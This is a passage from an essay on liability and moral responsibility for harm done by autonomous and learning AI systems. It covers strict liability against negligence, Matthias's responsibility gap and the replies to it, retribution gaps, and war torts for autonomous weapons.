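| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
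| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the last column is far smaller than the one before it. The comprehensive programme is the cheapest when everyone's losses are counted, at $400 million in total. Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic programme because its own total cost would be $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

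Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives a better incentive here because a careful company may escape liability. His figures only partly support this. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company will adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the company will find it cheaper to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. The figures leave out damage to the company's reputation, which might change its choice. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule creates enough care against harm on this scale, and wants regulators to act beforehand.

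He also warns that any form of liability discourages companies from investigating their own systems, because the results may become evidence against them. One remedy he suggests is to impose extra damages on a company that injured someone and had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk.

### The responsibility gap

Compensation does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. The philosophical debate on that question began with Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument has three steps:

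1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions, which together give them control.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge of a learning machine's future behaviour, or enough control over it, to meet this condition.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias contrasts these machines with a candle. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, the operator of a more complicated machine learns from the manual what to expect, and so control passes to her.

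A learning machine can behave in ways that no manual describes. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such mistakes in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

### Knowledge and control

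The first step needs a qualification. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) accepts that responsibility requires control, but points out that people can deserve blame for harm they did not foresee if they took too little care to find out whether they would cause it. The robot dog's manufacturer could have tested what the dog learned in homes with small children, or limited its speed.

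Porter and colleagues also divide the loss of control in the second step into two parts. Engineers may lose control over what a system can do, or may no longer understand how it decides what to do. They might give a car the ability to overtake without understanding when it will do so. A robotaxi whose policy stays fixed between updates mainly raises the problem of understanding. The robot dog raises both problems because it acquires new abilities after the sale. The 2025 paper *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* similarly calls the usual concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

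Someone who cannot control how a machine behaves may still control whether it runs. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes this point in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A robotaxi company can likewise keep its fleet off the road. This moral argument parallels Abungu's legal argument that developers choose unpredictability.

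Matthias partly anticipated the reply. He allows that the manufacturer of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but adds that there may be no safer alternative and that society sometimes accepts a risky technology for its benefits. A manager who sends out a thousand carefully tested cars may know that one of them will probably kill somebody eventually. It seems wrong to blame her for that death if the risk was justified, but she is to blame if it was not, even though she could not predict which car would cause it. Matthias's argument leaves out whether the risk was justified.

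### Does autonomy excuse anyone?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does, and challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when they occur. An engineer who deploys an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the danger, or who intends it to do harm, is plainly to blame if it injures someone. That leaves cases in which everyone took proper care. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine are not to blame for its accidents either, so Königs asks what conduct autonomy is supposed to excuse.

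A believer in responsibility gaps could answer by comparing the machine with the person it replaces. A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at her phone is at fault for the death, but if a carefully developed robotaxi fails to detect the same pedestrian, the death may be nobody's fault. Himmelreich, whose definition Königs discusses, describes a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for the machine's act but a person who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that the comparison is unclear, because a person might do the same thing with or without fault. This objection holds for a single accident but is weaker for a whole fleet. Many crashes today result from careless driving, and replacing the drivers with carefully developed machines would replace some of those crashes with accidents that are nobody's fault. Most of us would probably accept that if far fewer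 people died.

Königs also argues that such gaps would do little harm. Careless developers would still be blameworthy, so the gaps would not free developers to be careless, which is a common fear. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about words, since Königs says that if the term "responsibility gap" implies a problem, he would conclude that responsibility gaps do not exist.

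### Accepting responsibility in advance

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm by AI simply through a speech act, as they do when making a promise. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A robotaxi company could make a similar declaration, and Britain's authorised self-driving entity already takes on a similar responsibility in law.

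Such a promise can create real duties to investigate, explain, apologise and pay. It is much less clear that a promise can make anyone guilty. If a manager offers to take the blame for an employee's carelessness, people may admire her, but they will still think the employee was at fault. Where nobody was careless, punishing the person who made the promise would mean punishing someone who had done nothing wrong. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, treats the gap as several problems, which would explain how a promise can solve some of them and leave others.

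### Is the gap new?

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* compares autonomous systems with lifts, which needed human operators a century ago. When lifts became automatic, liability for accidents moved to the manufacturer, the building's owner or the passenger, depending on what went wrong, and nobody claimed there was a responsibility gap. The comparison is imperfect because those lifts followed fixed instructions. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor.

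Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. *Responsibility gaps and technology* likewise attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

Porter and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that delegating a task to anyone, even another person, leaves some gap, because the delegate may act against the delegator's wishes, but that delegating to an autonomous system makes the gap substantially wider. One of Matthias's own examples suggests that the problem is old. A NASA technician steers a Mars vehicle from Earth, with poor visibility and a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. The vehicle does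 not learn, so learning machines may only make a familiar kind of case more common.

### The desire for punishment

John Danaher fears that a "retribution gap" will damage trust in the legal system, even if victims receive full compensation. Königs reports Danaher's account of this gap as a mismatch between people's desire to see someone punished and the absence of anyone who deserves it. A robot is not a fit target for punishment, and Danaher holds that a person who was merely negligent is not one either.

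Königs replies that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, which may satisfy some of the demand for punishment, and that the law should not cater to a desire for retribution anyway. But people might still lose trust in the courts, as Danaher fears, whether or not their desire for punishment is justified. They might also demand punishment for whoever is closest to the machine, as Elish warned when she described moral crumple zones.

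### Autonomous weapons

The responsibility gap is hardest to dismiss in war. Compensation and an honest investigation may be all that anyone can fairly demand after a robotaxi kills someone. But when soldiers massacre civilians, people expect those responsible to stand trial, and compensating the families does not replace a conviction.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so using an autonomous weapon is wrong if nobody is responsible for what it does. His deeper reason is that killing people without anyone answering for their deaths denies them respect. In words Königs quotes, it is to "treat our enemy like vermin".

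Königs answers that the accepted rules of war concern what happens to people, not who is responsible for it. Attackers must aim only at military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means feasible. A weapon can meet or break each rule whether or not anyone is to blame. He adds that an army can show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute of silence, and above all by killing fewer civilians.

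The last of these points is strong if the weapons do kill fewer civilians. A monument seems a poor substitute for an explanation of why somebody's family died. Königs may also separate the rules too sharply from the people who follow them. A commander has to judge before an attack whether the expected harm is proportionate, and she cannot do this well if she cannot predict what the weapon will do. Unpredictability would then be a reason not to use the weapon, even if someone could be blamed afterwards.

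Königs's main argument does not close a gap in criminal law. Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody would then be guilty of a war crime under international law. A commander who was only negligent could deserve moral blame, as Königs says, without being a war criminal.

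Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, under a new category she called war torts. States can pay compensation, and they decide which weapons to buy and how thoroughly to test them. War torts would supplement criminal trials, so anyone who deliberately used a weapon against civilians could still be prosecuted. Enforcement would be difficult because victims would need a court or commission with power over the state that harmed them. A rich state might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

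Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention on conventional weapons. They disagree about whether rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. Even with non-binding rules, governments could ask commanders to know a weapon's limits and to approve the place and duration of each attack. This would restore some of the knowledge and control that Matthias thought were missing.
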